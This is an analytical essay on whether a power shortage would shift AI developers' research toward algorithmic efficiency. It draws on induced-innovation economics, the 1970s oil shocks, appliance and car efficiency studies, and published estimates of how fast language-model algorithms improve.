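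A developer would probably keep working on both efficiency and capability. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models AI systems that do AI research with a fixed amount of compute. The tasks that AI cannot do become the bottleneck if only efficiency improves, and the same compute has to cover more and more tasks if only capability improves. The model is about research rather than products, but the same reasoning limits how many staff a developer would move to efficiency.

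### What is known about the elasticity

The most important elasticity of substitution is therefore between effective compute and the other things that make an AI product valuable, including skilled staff, data and new capabilities. Available estimates measure only related quantities.

Tadepalli reports that models of AI-driven growth set the elasticity between tasks at 0.5 to 0.67, and uses 0.61. At that value, halving compute would raise relative algorithmic efficiency by about 30%. But the figures come from data on capital and labor in whole economies, and they may not apply to AI developers. Tadepalli allows for any value from 0 to 0.83.

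Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data from the AI developers OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They compared each company's compute per employee with wages relative to the price of compute. Compute became much cheaper relative to staff and the companies used much more of it, which gave an elasticity of 2.58. But larger models also require larger experiments, whatever compute costs. Accounting for this lowered the estimate to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

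If these numbers also applied to making AI products, halving compute could do anything from doubling relative algorithmic efficiency to cutting it by two thirds. They are weak evidence even for research, because they come from only 27 observations, one per company per year. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. The estimate that final training runs take only about 10% of research and development compute suggests that research uses more compute than final training, not less.

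*Directed technical change as a response to natural-resource scarcity* (Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson, 2019) estimates a short-run elasticity of substitution near zero between fossil energy and other inputs. Compute is probably similar. Once a model is in use, a thousand-token reply takes a fixed number of operations, however many people the developer hires. Over several years, developers can replace more compute, for example by paying experts to write better training data or by building small specialized models. So σ is probably below 1 for the first year or two, which favors a shift toward algorithms, and is harder to guess after that.

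### A quantity limit and its shadow price

Hicks wrote about prices, but a developer under a power ceiling may pay the same 8 cents per kilowatt-hour as before, so its electricity bill gives it no new reason to economize. The shadow price of power has changed, however. This is the most the developer would pay for one more unit if it could get it, which equals what that unit would earn after all other costs.

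The shadow price can be far above the market price. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, estimates that AI cloud companies, which rent out computing, take in $10–12 billion a year per gigawatt. Epoch AI's estimates imply that a site with 1 GW of computing equipment costs about $7.9 billion a year, excluding electricity. Another gigawatt would therefore earn roughly $2–4 billion a year before the power bill, or about 30 to 58 cents per kilowatt-hour, which is 3.5 to 7 times the market price. The calculation is crude, because the two estimates come from different sources and the revenue figure is for cloud companies rather than AI developers. It also assumes that the developer could get chips for the new site.

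The developer has the same reason to economize as if it paid that much, because any kilowatt-hour one team uses is unavailable to another team that could earn money with it. In a numerical example from Acemoglu's 2010 paper, a minimum wage 25% above the market wage reduces employment by about half and raises an index of how far technology replaces labor with capital from 0.75 to 0.80. Cutting the supply of workers by the same amount would raise the index equally. This equivalence holds only if employers want fewer workers when wages are higher, even after technology has adjusted.

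Some evidence also comes from real quantity limits. The European Union caps total emissions from large industrial sites and lets companies trade permits. Hémous cites a comparison of similar firms inside and outside the system, which found that the system increased green innovation by 10%. Permits have a visible price, though, so managers can easily work out what a saving is worth, while a developer under a power ceiling has to estimate it.

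A shadow price also is not paid to the utilities that could end the shortage. In Latitude Media's *Needing both power and revenue data center construction faces hesitation*, the energy executive Brian Janous argues that every watt is now worth more than its price, and that utilities would build faster if they received the difference. Because they do not, the shortage may last longer, which would give AI developers more time to respond.

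Developers' incentive to research more efficient algorithms depends heavily on how long they expect the power shortage to last. A shortage that will end in 18 months adds little to the value of research that takes two years to produce a usable method. In Hémous's model, a cap on energy that keeps tightening leads to permanently more energy-saving innovation. If the power shortage is mostly a delay, as it seems to be for large developers so far, the incentive to start long research projects is much weaker than the current shadow price suggests.

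### Algorithms save more than electricity

A better algorithm reduces the need for chips, buildings and cooling as well as power. Electricity is only about 7% of the cost of computing, so developers already had nearly all of their incentive to improve algorithms when power was plentiful. If power has become the scarce input, Hicks's argument would seem to imply more inventions that save power in particular, such as more efficient chips, better cooling and lower-precision arithmetic.

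The best reply is that under a power limit, anything that saves compute also saves power. Suppose a new method doubles what a 1 GW site can do. Without the limit, the developer could get the same result by building a second site for $8.5 billion a year, so the method is worth about that much. With the limit, the developer can't build a second site, so the method is worth the revenue the developer would otherwise lose, which SemiAnalysis estimates at $10–12 billion a year.

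That increases the incentive, but only by about 20% to 40%. The increase would be larger if the ceiling applied to every developer, because the price of AI services would rise. Still, algorithmic research was already worth a lot without a power limit, which is a reason to doubt that a limit would transform it.

Saving power and improving algorithms are also becoming harder to tell apart. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) argues that better transistors no longer provide enough of the gain in efficiency, so more of it has to come from numerical precision, memory system design, custom software for particular chips, and routing, which sends each token through only part of a model. This work raises the amount of useful computing per joule, and much of it would also count as algorithmic progress in a broad sense.

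These savings also might not relieve the shortage. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) argues that developers tend to reinvest them in deeper reasoning and larger deployments.

### Compute was scarce before

Developers were already short of compute before power became a problem, so a limit on power may give them little new reason to pursue efficiency. Acemoglu's discussion of carbon taxes gives this view some support. In that model, a tax on pollution always encourages cleaner technology, but the shift in technology is certain to raise output only if there was little or no tax to begin with. Further increases in the tax can push firms into technology that costs more than it contributes. Similarly, a developer that has been short of compute for years may have already done most of the worthwhile efficiency research.

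However, compute can always become scarcer. A two-year freeze on power could leave a developer with a quarter of the compute it would otherwise have had. At σ = 0.5, relative algorithmic efficiency would double in the long run in response. If the developer gets around part of the limit and its compute falls short by a factor of only 1.8, relative efficiency would rise by a factor of about 1.3. Both gains would be noticeable but too small to make up for the missing power.

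China provides some evidence that developers already short of compute can still shift their research toward saving it. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) compared Chinese AI research before and after the United States restricted exports of advanced chips in October 2022. Afterwards, Chinese researchers put relatively more emphasis on topics that save compute, such as compression, more efficient ways to run models, and fine-tuning that adjusts only a small part of a model.

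This is only an association, and Chinese government policy could also explain it. The government was promoting open models that companies could run and adapt on their own computers, which requires many of the same techniques. A change in what researchers publish also does not show how much more efficient their models became. But the change is in the direction one would expect if σ is below 1.

### When power returns

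The theory gives less support to the idea that a temporary shortage would permanently put AI on a better path. If compute and other inputs are complements, the reward for increasing effective compute falls once power is plentiful again, and researchers return to the work they had neglected. The efficiency lead gained during the shortage then shrinks over time.

A temporary push can have permanent effects in the version of Hémous's model where the inputs are substitutes. Researchers then favor whichever technology is already more advanced, so a subsidy that lasts long enough for clean energy to overtake dirty energy can permanently change the direction of innovation. But with substitutes, a shortage of compute would drive researchers away from algorithmic efficiency. In these models, no single elasticity of substitution produces both a shift toward algorithms during the shortage and a self-sustaining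 lead afterwards.

A developer would still have its improved algorithms when the new power arrived, and could use them with all of that power. But it would have fewer new capabilities, because some of the staff time that would have gone into developing them went into improving the algorithms instead.

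## What the 1970s oil shocks did to innovation

The energy crises of the 1970s are a well-documented case of an important input suddenly becoming scarce. Arab oil producers stopped selling to the United States in 1973, and fuel prices jumped. Prices rose steeply again at the end of the decade, peaked in 1981, and then fell for most of the next two decades. Economists can therefore study whether scarcity led to more efficient technology and how people used that technology once energy was cheap again.

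### Output per unit of energy

Hassler and colleagues looked for a response in the whole American economy between 1949 and 2009. They treat national output as the product of fossil energy (E) and a bundle of capital and labor (K and L):

output = [(1 − γ)(A × K^0.3 × L^0.7)^((σ−1)/σ) + γ(A_E × E)^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

As in Acemoglu's model, σ is the elasticity of substitution. A_E is the level of energy-saving technology, A is the level of technology that saves capital and labor, and γ is a constant that sets the weight of energy.

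Nobody can observe A_E directly, but economists can calculate it if they assume that firms buy fuel until the last unit earns only what it costs. Rearranging the formula then gives

A_E = (output / E) × (energy's share of output / γ)^(σ/(σ−1))

The answer depends heavily on σ. At 0.8 the exponent is −4, so if energy's share of output doubles, the calculated level of technology falls by 94%. An earlier version of the research, *Energy-Saving Technical Change* (Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson, 2012), tries this value and gets nonsensical results, in which energy-saving technology collapses after the first oil shock and rises by 350% in one year of the 1990s. In reality, firms went on using nearly as much fuel when its price rose, so energy's share of output rose and fell with the price.

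With σ close to zero, the calculated technology grows fairly smoothly. Formal estimates put σ at 0.054 or 0.005, depending on the statistical method, so American firms could hardly replace energy with anything else within a year. The 2012 method tends somewhat toward low estimates because it treats large swings in technology as unlikely. That assumption seems fair, since engineers don't forget how to build an efficient boiler when oil becomes expensive. The later estimates, which also allow research to respond to prices, are still close to zero.

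Setting σ at 0.02 gives these growth rates for energy-saving technology:

| Period | Price of fossil fuel | Growth of A_E per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1949–1973 | falling | 0.15% |
| 1973–1981 | rising steeply | 3.69% |
| 1982–1998 | falling | 1.80% |
| Late 1990s–2009 | mostly rising | 2.35% |

Energy efficiency began to grow rapidly at about the time fuel became expensive. In the later version of the paper, it grew by an average of 2.54% a year from 1973 to 2009, enough for each unit of energy to do about 2.5 times as much by the end of the period.

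This is less direct evidence of invention than it seems. When σ is almost zero, energy's share hardly affects the calculation, and A_E is nearly the same as output per unit of fuel. That ratio also improves when a factory installs insulation that has been on sale for years, or when an economy makes less steel and provides more services. Hassler and colleagues repeated the calculation for manufacturing alone and found a similar but less pronounced break around 1973, so the growth of services is not the whole explanation. Shifts from one kind of manufacturing to another could still account for part of the change, and expensive fuel may have caused some of those shifts.

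When fuel prices fell after the oil shocks, improvement in energy-saving technology slowed by about half but did not stop. The technology grew twelve times as fast between 1982 and 1998 as it had before 1973, although prices were falling in both periods. This difference is harder to explain, but perhaps firms were still replacing old equipment with designs from the crisis years, or still feared another shock.

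### What the economy gave up

As energy-saving technology sped up, technology that saves capital and labor slowed down. In the 2012 version, one percentage point less growth in capital- and labor-saving technology went with 1.23 points more growth in energy-saving technology. This would be expected if a fixed number of researchers moved from one kind of work to the other, as an AI developer's staff might under a limit on electric power.

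There are several reasons to be careful with this result. The slowdown began around 1970, before the first oil shock, so expensive oil can't have started it. The trade-off between the two kinds of technology barely shows from one year to the next and appears only over longer periods. The total amount of research is also an input to the model, so the model can't be used to judge whether the oil shocks led to more research overall.

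It is also unclear how much other growth the economy had to give up. In the 2019 version, the economy gains an estimated 14 or so points of energy-saving growth in the long run for each point of other growth it loses, more than ten times the earlier figure. Hassler and colleagues are accordingly optimistic in the published article. They conclude that new technology makes energy much easier to replace over the long run than in any single year, and that consumption could keep growing even if energy prices rose forever.

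### Energy patents

Patents measure invention more directly than output per unit of fuel does. In *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, Popp (2002) used US patents from 1970 to 1994 and found that higher energy prices clearly increased energy-saving innovation. Hassler and colleagues cite Popp's long-run elasticity as 0.35, so a 10% higher price eventually led to about 3.5% more energy patenting, and a doubled price would have led to about 27% more.

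In the working-paper version, Popp (1999) sorted patents into 22 groups, half about supplying energy (such as solar power) and half about using less of it (such as recovering waste heat from factories). The count covers American inventors and leaves out patents held by government agencies. Popp dated each patent by its application date, which is closer than the approval date to when the research was done.

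Popp also measured each group as a share of all successful American patent applications, because the total changed a great deal for unrelated reasons. The total fell from about 55,000 in 1971 to under 32,000 in 1985, then recovered. A raw count would have made energy research look weaker than it was.

Inventors responded quickly. In most groups, patent applications jumped during the energy crises, and they were much more closely correlated with the same year's energy prices than with earlier years' prices. Some groups followed other costs. For example, patents on continuous casting, a way of making steel that wastes less raw material, rose with the price of ore.

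Patenting in most groups also peaked early, in the late 1970s, even though energy prices kept rising until 1981. Popp attributes this to diminishing returns, since inventors had already made the easier improvements and further research was less productive. Popp tested this by using citations of older patents in newer ones to measure how useful existing knowledge was in each year. More useful knowledge led to more patents, and leaving it out of the analysis made the effect of prices look smaller than it was.

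Public research money could explain some of the pattern, since the government had its own reasons to fund energy research when prices were high. Popp controls for federal spending, using earlier spending and the president's party to isolate changes in spending that did not simply follow energy prices. The control is imperfect, because a new president may also change what private inventors expect from regulation. But patenting began to fall under President Carter, when political support for energy research was at its highest, so public money is unlikely to have been the main cause of the rise and fall.

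### Air conditioners and water heaters

Many patents never become products. In *The Induced Innovation Hypothesis and Energy-Saving Technological Change*, Newell, Jaffe and Stavins looked instead at products on sale. They collected data on 735 room air conditioners, 275 central air conditioners and 415 gas water heaters, mainly from Sears catalogs published between 1958 and 1993. They estimated what it cost at each date to make a model with a given capacity and energy use.

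Average efficiency can improve because all models become cheaper to make, because efficiency becomes cheaper compared with other features, or because manufacturers offer more of the efficient models they already know how to build. Energy prices had no detectable effect on the overall rate of innovation. Higher prices did make efficiency cheaper in air conditioners, but not in water heaters. A 10% higher electricity price reduced the extra cost of an efficient air conditioner by about a tenth. Higher prices also led manufacturers to offer a more efficient selection of all three products studied.

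| | Room air conditioners | Central air conditioners | Gas water heaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in average efficiency, 1973–1993 (central: to 1988) | 30% | 59% | 11% |
| Share due to energy prices | 28% | 27% | 46% |
| Share due to efficiency standards | 24% | no standards yet | 68% |
| Share due to neither | 43% | 62% | −10% |

The shares are imprecise, and they don't add up to 100% because the effects interact. For room air conditioners, higher prices raised efficiency by an estimated 8.2%, with a standard error of 5 points, so the true effect could be close to zero. The estimate for central air conditioners is more precise.

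The effects of efficiency standards are easy to mistake for innovation. Average efficiency rose faster after Congress passed minimum standards in 1987, but Newell and colleagues think this was mainly because manufacturers dropped their least efficient models. There were also large gains that neither prices nor standards explain, so much of the improvement after 1973 would probably have happened anyway.

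Water heaters improved least even though their fuel became expensive fastest. The price of natural gas rose by 69% relative to manufacturing costs, and the price of electricity by 24%. This was likely because the efficiency of water heaters was much harder to improve. In 1975, cutting energy use by 10% added 4% to the cost of a room air conditioner and 40% to that of a water heater. Scarcity leads to a lot of innovation only where the next improvement is fairly cheap.

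Information mattered too. For room air conditioners and water heaters, Newell and colleagues found no clear response to energy prices until the government required labels showing how much energy each model used, though they allow that something else may have changed at the same time. Lack of information should be a smaller obstacle in AI, because developers pay for their own computing and can measure what each experiment costs.

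Even when manufacturers wanted to respond, they needed time. Retooling and redesigning a single model took about one and a half to two years, and a whole product line took longer. Newell and colleagues therefore assume a three-year delay between a change in energy prices and a change in technology. The selection of room air conditioners kept adjusting for up to five years.

### Cars after gasoline became cheap

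American cars are the best example of what happened to efficient technology after the shortage. Gasoline prices, adjusted for inflation, fell by 30% between 1980 and 2004. In *Automobiles on Steroids*, Knittel (2011) analyzed nearly all cars and light trucks sold in the United States between 1980 and 2006, and estimated for each year the fuel economy of a vehicle with a given weight, horsepower and torque (the turning force of the engine). Fuel economy rose by 15% over the period, but could have risen by nearly 60% if weight, horsepower and torque had stayed at their 1980 levels.

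Manufacturers used most of the gains in fuel efficiency to sell heavier and more powerful vehicles. MIT News reports that average weight rose by 26% and horsepower by 107%. If vehicles had kept the size and power typical of 1980, they would have averaged about 37 miles per gallon instead of around 27.

Knittel estimates that for cars, a 10% reduction in weight went with 4.2% better fuel economy, and a 10% reduction in horsepower with 2.6%. If these figures roughly hold for all vehicles, the added weight reduced fuel economy by about 9% and the added horsepower by about 17%. Buyers also moved from cars to light trucks, which grew from about 20% of sales in 1980 to 51% in 2004.

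Technology continued to improve while gasoline was cheap, but more slowly. In one of Knittel's main models, the fuel economy of a car with fixed weight and power improved by about 3.6% a year from 1980 to 1986 and 1.5% a year from 1986 to 2006. The early improvements included fuel injection, which replaced the carburetor, and front-wheel drive.

It is hard to say how much of the fast early progress was due to gasoline prices, because federal fuel-economy standards for cars also rose while gasoline was expensive, from 18 to 27.5 miles per gallon between 1978 and 1985. Knittel compared annual progress with both. A doubling of the gasoline price was associated with progress about 2 percentage points faster each year, while the effect of stricter standards was less certain. But the comparison uses only 26 annual observations, the link is weaker for light trucks, and Knittel warns against drawing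 strong conclusions from the results.

In the car patents that Hémous discusses, higher fuel prices did not clearly increase patents on efficient engines. Knittel measured vehicles on sale, so some of the fast progress in the early 1980s may have come from manufacturers adopting existing inventions.

The car evidence is mixed on whether capability jumps when scarcity ends. Once fuel was cheap, manufacturers used technology that could have saved fuel to improve performance instead, much as an AI developer with more electricity might use more efficient algorithms to build more capable models. But horsepower took about 26 years to double. More than half of the technical progress over the period came after 1986, so manufacturers were not relying mainly on methods from the crisis years.

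Cars may be a poor test of how suddenly this can happen, because gasoline became cheap over several years and manufacturers needed time to redesign their cars. Priorities could change somewhat faster. Between 2004 and 2008, gasoline prices rose over 70% and the average fuel economy of new cars rose roughly 10%.

### Cheap gas from shale

The American shale boom shows what may happen to research when an energy source suddenly becomes plentiful. New drilling methods made natural gas much cheaper to extract. Hémous describes a model of coal, natural gas and green energy, developed with Acemoglu, Aghion and Barrage (2023) and fitted to the US electricity sector. In the model, better gas extraction shifts innovation from green energy toward fossil-fuel electricity.

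The direction of the effect is plausible, since cheap gas makes gas technology more profitable and shrinks the market for its competitors. But a model cannot show how much of the actual change in green patenting was due to gas. Subsidies changed and solar panels became much cheaper over the same years, and either could also have affected research.

The parallel with AI is also limited. Gas and green energy are substitutes, because a utility can get the same electricity from either. An efficient algorithm makes each unit of electric power more useful rather than replacing it. The shale boom is more relevant to work that replaces computing, such as writing better training data. Developers might well lose interest in some of that work once power became plentiful.

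### How far the evidence applies to AI

In the 1970s, fuel scarcity mostly meant high prices. There were some real shortages, but a firm that needed more fuel could usually buy it. American fossil fuel use kept growing after the early 1970s, though more slowly. An AI developer facing a limit on electric power can't pay more to carry on as before, so it would have to economize sooner.

The price of oil was public, however, so every inventor in the country could see it and knew that a fuel-saving device would have many buyers. The shadow price of power exists only inside companies that are short of it. This matters less if developers do most algorithmic research themselves, but chip designers, universities and small software companies may respond less than they would to a visible price.

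Popp's elasticity allows a rough estimate of the response. A power limit makes a better algorithm about 20% to 40% more valuable, according to the earlier estimate based on SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI figures. With an elasticity of 0.35, that would increase research on algorithms by about 7% to 12%. The elasticity comes from energy patents, and AI is a very different industry, but the result suggests that a power limit would change research priorities only modestly.

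The car figures allow for a much stronger response. Car technology improved about 2.4 times as fast in the early 1980s as in the following two decades. If a developer's compute stays flat for a year instead of quadrupling, its algorithmic efficiency has to rise twelvefold instead of threefold to make up the difference. At threefold a year, a twelvefold gain would take about 2.3 years, so algorithmic progress would have to become about 2.3 times as fast. A response as strong as the carmakers' would be just about enough.

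AI developers probably could not match this. Carmakers faced legal standards as well as expensive gasoline, and they could replace old technology such as the carburetor. American firms had also made almost no progress in saving energy for over two decades before 1973, so many easy improvements probably remained. Algorithmic progress, however, is already fast, and AI developers had strong reasons to save computing before power became scarce.

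AI developers could respond faster than manufacturers did. Appliance makers and carmakers had to change their factories before a new idea could save any energy, but an AI developer can use a better training method in its next model. Patents are therefore a better guide than products to how quickly developers would respond. Energy patents rose within about a year of higher prices, then began to fall while prices were still rising. If algorithmic research follows the same pattern, a power limit might produce a burst of improvements in its first few years and fewer after that.

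The most important difference is that energy research did not run mainly on oil. An engineer working on a better engine in 1975 needed some gasoline for tests, but gasoline was a small part of the cost of the work. Expensive oil therefore made the research more valuable without making it much harder. AI research runs on the computing that a power ceiling restricts, so a ceiling would also limit how many experiments researchers could run. The evidence from the 1970s does not include this effect, so it probably overstates how much AI developers could speed up their research.

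## How fast algorithms become more efficient

The calculations so far assume that algorithmic efficiency triples each year while compute quadruples. The growth rate of compute is fairly well known, but the estimate for algorithms comes from much less reliable studies. Those studies all cover years when compute was growing fast, and some of the gains they attribute to algorithms seem to have depended on that growth.

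### Measuring efficiency

Newer models usually have both better methods and more compute, so anyone measuring algorithmic progress has to decide how much of the improvement to credit to each.

The most direct approach is to compare models of equal capability. Researchers pick a level of performance and track how quickly the least compute needed to reach it falls. The 44-fold gain in image classification was measured this way. The method needs little theory, but few models perform at the same level and developers often keep their compute secret, so a trend may be based on only a handful of models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) gives an example of how misleading the resulting estimate can be. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the training compute. If that rate continued for a year, efficiency would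 improve more than 200-million-fold.

Another approach is to fit a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's performance from its size and the amount of text it learned from:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the error that would remain however large the model became. The other letters are constants that researchers estimate from data. To add a time trend, they assume that a newer model performs as if it had more parameters and more text than it has, and that this advantage grows by a fixed percentage each year. They take the percentage that best fits the data as the rate of algorithmic progress.

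In an ablation study, researchers switch one component of a modern model back to an older version and measure how much more compute the model then needs to reach the same loss. Because this is an experiment rather than a statistical estimate, it identifies the cause of a gain. But nobody can afford to repeat a full-size training run for every component, so public ablation studies mostly use small models.

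### The historical estimate

In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) fitted a scaling law with a time trend to 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the compute needed to predict text equally well halved every 8.4 months, a gain of about 2.7 times a year. The 95% confidence interval runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, which corresponds to gains of 6.3 to 1.8 times a year. They tried about 90 versions of the formula, and the ten that predicted best gave a similar central estimate with a wider interval.

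If the trend held from 2014 to 2023, algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient. Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same years, so it contributed more.

Ho and colleagues are themselves wary of the 22,000 figure. Their data show no gain as large as 10,000 times. Developers adopted better methods and bigger computers at the same time, so the effects of the two are hard to separate statistically. The formula also assumes that every lab has equally good software in a given year. According to Epoch AI, dropping that assumption could lower the estimated growth rate by up to a factor of nine.

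### Looking for the 22,000-fold gain

If algorithms improved that much, it should be possible to list the inventions responsible. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to do so, starting with ablations of components that developers had changed, such as the way a model keeps track of word order and the procedure that adjusts its parameters during training. Most of these changes had a compute-equivalent gain below 2.

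The gains also overlap. The largest change in the period was the move from the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time, to the Transformer, which appeared in 2017 and which nearly all current language models use. Multiplying the separate gains, including this one, predicts a 21.7-fold improvement over the LSTM, but a small model with all the changes achieved only a 7.9-fold improvement.

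Gundlach and colleagues then included published estimates for three changes they had not tested: better training data (3×), better ways of splitting text into tokens (1.6×), and mixture-of-experts designs, which send each token through only part of the model (2×). Combined with the changes they had tested, these gave a gain of about 76×, which left a factor of about 290 to explain.

Their explanation is that some of the improvements are scale-dependent. They trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes, the largest with 29 million parameters, and compared how quickly each design improved with more compute. At a fairly poor level of performance the Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient, and at a better level it was 29 times as efficient. Extending the curves to the training budgets of 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, gives this reconstruction:

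| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the total (log scale) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling (a new way to divide compute between model size and text) | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360× | 100% |

Two scale-dependent improvements account for 88% of the reconstructed progress, measured in logarithms because the gains multiply. The reconstructed total is still smaller than 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. That gap might come from data, inventions nobody tested, or errors in the extrapolation.

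Those errors could be large. The LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the reconstruction extends them by about five orders of magnitude. The final experiments ran for three days on eight chips that were already several generations old. If the difference between the two slopes is off by 25%, the total could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860, even with the curves fixed to the measured results at 10¹⁶ FLOP. Researchers have also spent far more effort tuning Transformers than LSTMs, and a better-tuned LSTM might scale better than this one did. The conclusion that two changes produced most of the measured gain is more reliable because it held in these tests of the slope.

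The results also show that the measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on the older algorithm used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers that are identical except that each year's model is trained with more compute. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, but they stay twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers throughout. The comparison with LSTMs would therefore show rapid algorithmic progress even though the algorithm hadn't changed.

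### A gain that grows with compute

The change from Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling shows how this can happen. Both are rules for dividing a training budget between a larger model and more text. The Kaplan rule, from 2020, put most of any increase into the model. The Chinchilla rule, from 2022, increases the two about equally. Gundlach and colleagues derive the gain from switching:

gain = 1.85 × 10⁻²⁰ × C × (28,738/C^0.2482 + 20.34/C^0.0756)^6.512

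C is the compute that a developer spends under the old rule. Putting in three budgets gives:

| Training compute | Kaplan rule | Chinchilla rule | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ FLOP | 1.4 billion parameters, 12 billion tokens | 0.6 billion parameters, 26 billion tokens | 1.2× |
| 10²³ FLOP | 220 billion parameters, 75 billion tokens | 15 billion parameters, 1.1 trillion tokens | 7× |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 6.4 trillion parameters, 260 billion tokens | 120 billion parameters, 14 trillion tokens | 46× |

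At 10²⁰ FLOP the two rules recommend fairly similar models, so the choice between them hardly matters. At 10²⁵ FLOP the old rule recommends an enormous model trained on very little text, and a developer using the new rule could match it with about 2 × 10²³ FLOP. A researcher with only enough compute for the smallest of these runs would have seen a gain of 20% and might reasonably have moved on to something else.

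The figure of 46 is probably higher than what developers actually gained. Ho and colleagues calculate a gain of only 2 to 4 times for the largest models of their time, and it is unclear how many developers ever followed the old rule closely. But Ho and colleagues also find that the gain depends on scale.

In the formula, each tenfold increase in compute above 10²³ FLOP multiplies the gain by about 2.4 to 2.8. The Transformer's lead over the LSTM roughly doubles with each tenfold increase. The made-up example of overhang near the start was therefore somewhat generous, because it had a method's gain rise fivefold, from 2 to 10, over a tenfold increase in compute.

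### Progress on benchmarks

Users care more about what a model can do than about how well it predicts text. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 38 tests of skills such as mathematics and coding to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. They then assumed that

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

where k is how much extra compute helps and b is the quality of a model's algorithms and data. They estimated k from three generations of Meta's LLaMA models, because the models within each generation share a recipe and differ mainly in size. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

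The result is very sensitive to k. The LLaMA 2 models alone give an efficiency gain of 4 times a year, the LLaMA 3.1 models give 20 times, and the full range is 1 to 50 times.

This study comes closest to estimating what would happen if training compute stopped growing. The best models gained about 0.55 units of capability a year, roughly the distance between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. With compute held constant, they would still have gained about 0.3, though that estimate could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5. At 0.3, a freeze would remove a little under half of each year's progress. The estimate also assumes that better algorithms help equally at every scale, which there was too little data to test.

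Rates are much higher in studies of another kind of catch-up, which measure how soon a model trained with less compute can match an existing one. Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, tracked the least compute needed to reach each level of capability between 2023 and 2025, and found that it fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. Developers that are catching up can use distillation, which means training a small model on the output of a larger one. Epoch AI cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's capability with 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train the larger model. Developers at the frontier have no better model to copy, so they would make fewer gains of this type if a power limit held all of them back.

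### Better data or better models

Much of what these studies call algorithmic progress may come from better training data. Millidge (2025) argues this in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, partly on the evidence that two data-labeling companies, Scale AI and Surge AI, each had revenue of around $1 billion. That revenue shows that developers value data, but not how much compute the data saves.

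Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured this more directly. They trained small models with different combinations of public training recipes and public text collections representing the years 2019 to 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the six years, better data improved results as much as using 12.0 times the compute would have, and better models as much as using 3.7 times the compute. The two effects were mostly independent, so multiplying them gives a combined gain of about 44 times, or 1.9 times a year.

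Patel and Han doubt that the split is the same for large models. A small model can absorb only a limited amount, so it benefits a lot from carefully chosen text, while a large one may do better with more text of lower quality. They also think that research on models saved compute less often than it made larger training runs possible, by keeping them stable or making them fit in memory. Under a power ceiling, a technique that keeps training stable on ten times as many chips would have no immediate use.

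Byrnes (2026) is even more skeptical, arguing in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that improvements to the core learning method since 2018, apart from the Transformer and Chinchilla scaling, have probably saved less than a factor of 10 in total, or about 30% a year. Byrnes thinks the eight-month halving time is mostly an artifact of how Ho and colleagues measured it. If developers had switched to Transformers in 2018 and then changed only the size of their models, their method would still have shown steady algorithmic progress, because the Transformer's lead over older designs kept growing.

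Byrnes also warns about double counting. Suppose a company buys more chips, its utilization drops from 60% to 40%, and its engineers raise it back to 60%. The company may call this a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, while an outsider sees only more compute at the same utilization. Anyone who counts both the engineers' gain and the full increase in chips has counted part of the improvement twice.

As a check, Byrnes looks at nanochat, a small open model that matches GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train and nanochat costs $73, roughly 600 times less. Byrnes attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware, 5 to better learning methods, 2.5 to tuning for particular hardware and 8 to better data. Byrnes chose these guesses to multiply to the right total, and admits to having no experience training language models. They still show that a large fall in cost is compatible with modest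 progress in the core methods.

### Why the estimates differ

| Estimate | What it measures | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Easy benchmarks, with compute fixed at a small scale | 1.9× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Text prediction, rebuilt from known inventions, with compute growing | 2.1× |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Text prediction, with compute growing | 2.7× (1.8–6.3×) |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Many benchmarks, most capable models | 6× (1–50×) |
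| Epoch AI | Best guess for all training | 10× (2–50×) |
| Scher | Many benchmarks, cheapest model to catch up | 16–60× |

Estimates that include more sources of improvement are generally higher. The lower ones cover only pre-training. Benchmark scores also reflect some of the gains from later stages of training, which can be large. Epoch AI cites an estimate that early reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, achieved a roughly tenfold gain on some tests. Benchmarks may also overstate newer models' abilities, because developers train with popular tests in mind. Scher's estimate is the highest partly because it includes distillation.

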